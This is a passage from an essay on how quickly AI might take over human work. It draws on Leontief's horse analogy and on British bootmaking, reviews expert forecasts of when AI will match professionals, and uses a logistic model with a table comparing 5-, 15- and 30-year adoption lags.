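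This is a good argument against predicting AI's effects only from the spread of personal computers, but it also weakens predictions based on steam. If AI can take over most mental work and help with its own adoption, no earlier machine is a close match. The old cases would still help identify possible obstacles, but they would be less useful for estimating how long those obstacles will last.

### Leontief's horses

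In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with farm horses. Tractors had first reduced the need for horses and then almost eliminated it, and he expected machines that could do mental work to reduce the need for people in a similar way.

Engines at first increased the demand for horses, which is one reason to take the comparison seriously. Railroads carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them to and from the station. According to the American agricultural census of 1860, railroads tended to increase both the number and the value of horses. The number of horses on farms did not peak until 1918. So even a long period in which AI creates more work for people would not prove that it will always do so.

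Unlike horses, people can learn new kinds of work. Kishtainy cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's research on how technology creates tasks as well as removing them. His examples of new jobs include engineer, software designer and telephone operator. Machines later took over much of the telephone operators' work, so new tasks can be automated too. If AI learned each new mental task as quickly as people did, new tasks would protect workers much less than in the past.

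People also want more as they become richer. Forked Lightning points out that medicine has become far more effective since 1900, yet national health spending rose from 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent. But growing demand creates jobs only if employers need people to meet it.

Another common reply, that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, is correct because even very capable machines are limited in number and will do the work where they are most valuable. But a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. A horse could still pull a plow in 1955, but most farmers no longer kept one because its work was worth less than its feed and care.

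Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue in their 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote, so they could live on income from capital or on government payments even if wages fell. This seems the strongest of the replies, but it depends on who owns the machines and on what governments decide. It also gives no reason to expect that people will keep their jobs.

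The replacement of horses shows what could happen to workers if machines became better and cheaper at nearly everything people do. If machines take over only some of that work, the shoemakers who lost their trade are a better guide. Schneider and Vipond cite research on British bootmaking in which mechanization eliminated about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000. But the people in the old jobs did not move into the new ones.

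### Three possible speeds

Forecasts in 2026 disagreed about when AI would be able to do most mental work. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of AI meeting a lower standard before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg. His standard was roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can do.

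These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not how much employers will use it. People have often confused the two. In 1940 a congressional hearing was told that telephone service could be completely mechanized "in a few years", but it took 38 years. In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Eleven years later, the country had 22 million more jobs, according to Forked Lightning.

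The logistic curve offers a way to compare speeds of adoption. The calculation starts from the 2.2 percent of working hours that AI saved in mid-2026, and assumes that AI could eventually do all work, including physical work with the help of robots. For a share s, the number of years until it is reached is

years = [ln(s / (1 − s)) − ln(0.022 / 0.978)] × lag / 4.39.

With a 15-year lag, for example, AI reaches half of all hours after 3.79 × 15 / 4.39, or about 13 years.

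| 10–90 lag | 10% of hours | 50% of hours | 90% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2037 | 2052 | 2067 |
| 15 years | 2032 | 2039 | 2047 |
| 5 years | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |

A forecast of a 30-year lag assumes that AI will spread about as fast as tractors and electric motors did, with companies reorganizing slowly, people checking most of AI's work, and robots taking a long time to become useful.

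A 15-year lag is close to the cotton picker's. That estimate depends on AI soon becoming reliable enough to do whole jobs within existing companies, and on governments relaxing licensing rules, as Utah has begun to do.

A 5-year lag would be shorter than the lag for almost any change in the historical cases. For that to happen, AI would have to improve quickly, do most of the work of putting itself into use, and get enough chips and electricity. Customers and regulators would also have to accept it almost at once, and millions of capable robots would have to arrive within a few years. The need for robots makes a 5-year lag very unlikely for all work taken together, though it is more plausible for programming and other work done entirely on computers.

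The timing also depends on the largest share of work AI could ever do. If that share were half, then with a 15-year lag AI would account for a quarter of working hours in about 2037, and it would never reach the 50 percent in the table.

The three curves differ enough in their first years to offer an early test. By mid-2027, AI would be saving about 2.5 percent of working hours with a 30-year lag, 2.9 percent with a 15-year lag and 5.1 percent with a 5-year lag. Surveys could easily miss the difference between the first two figures, but they should be able to detect a rise to 5 percent.
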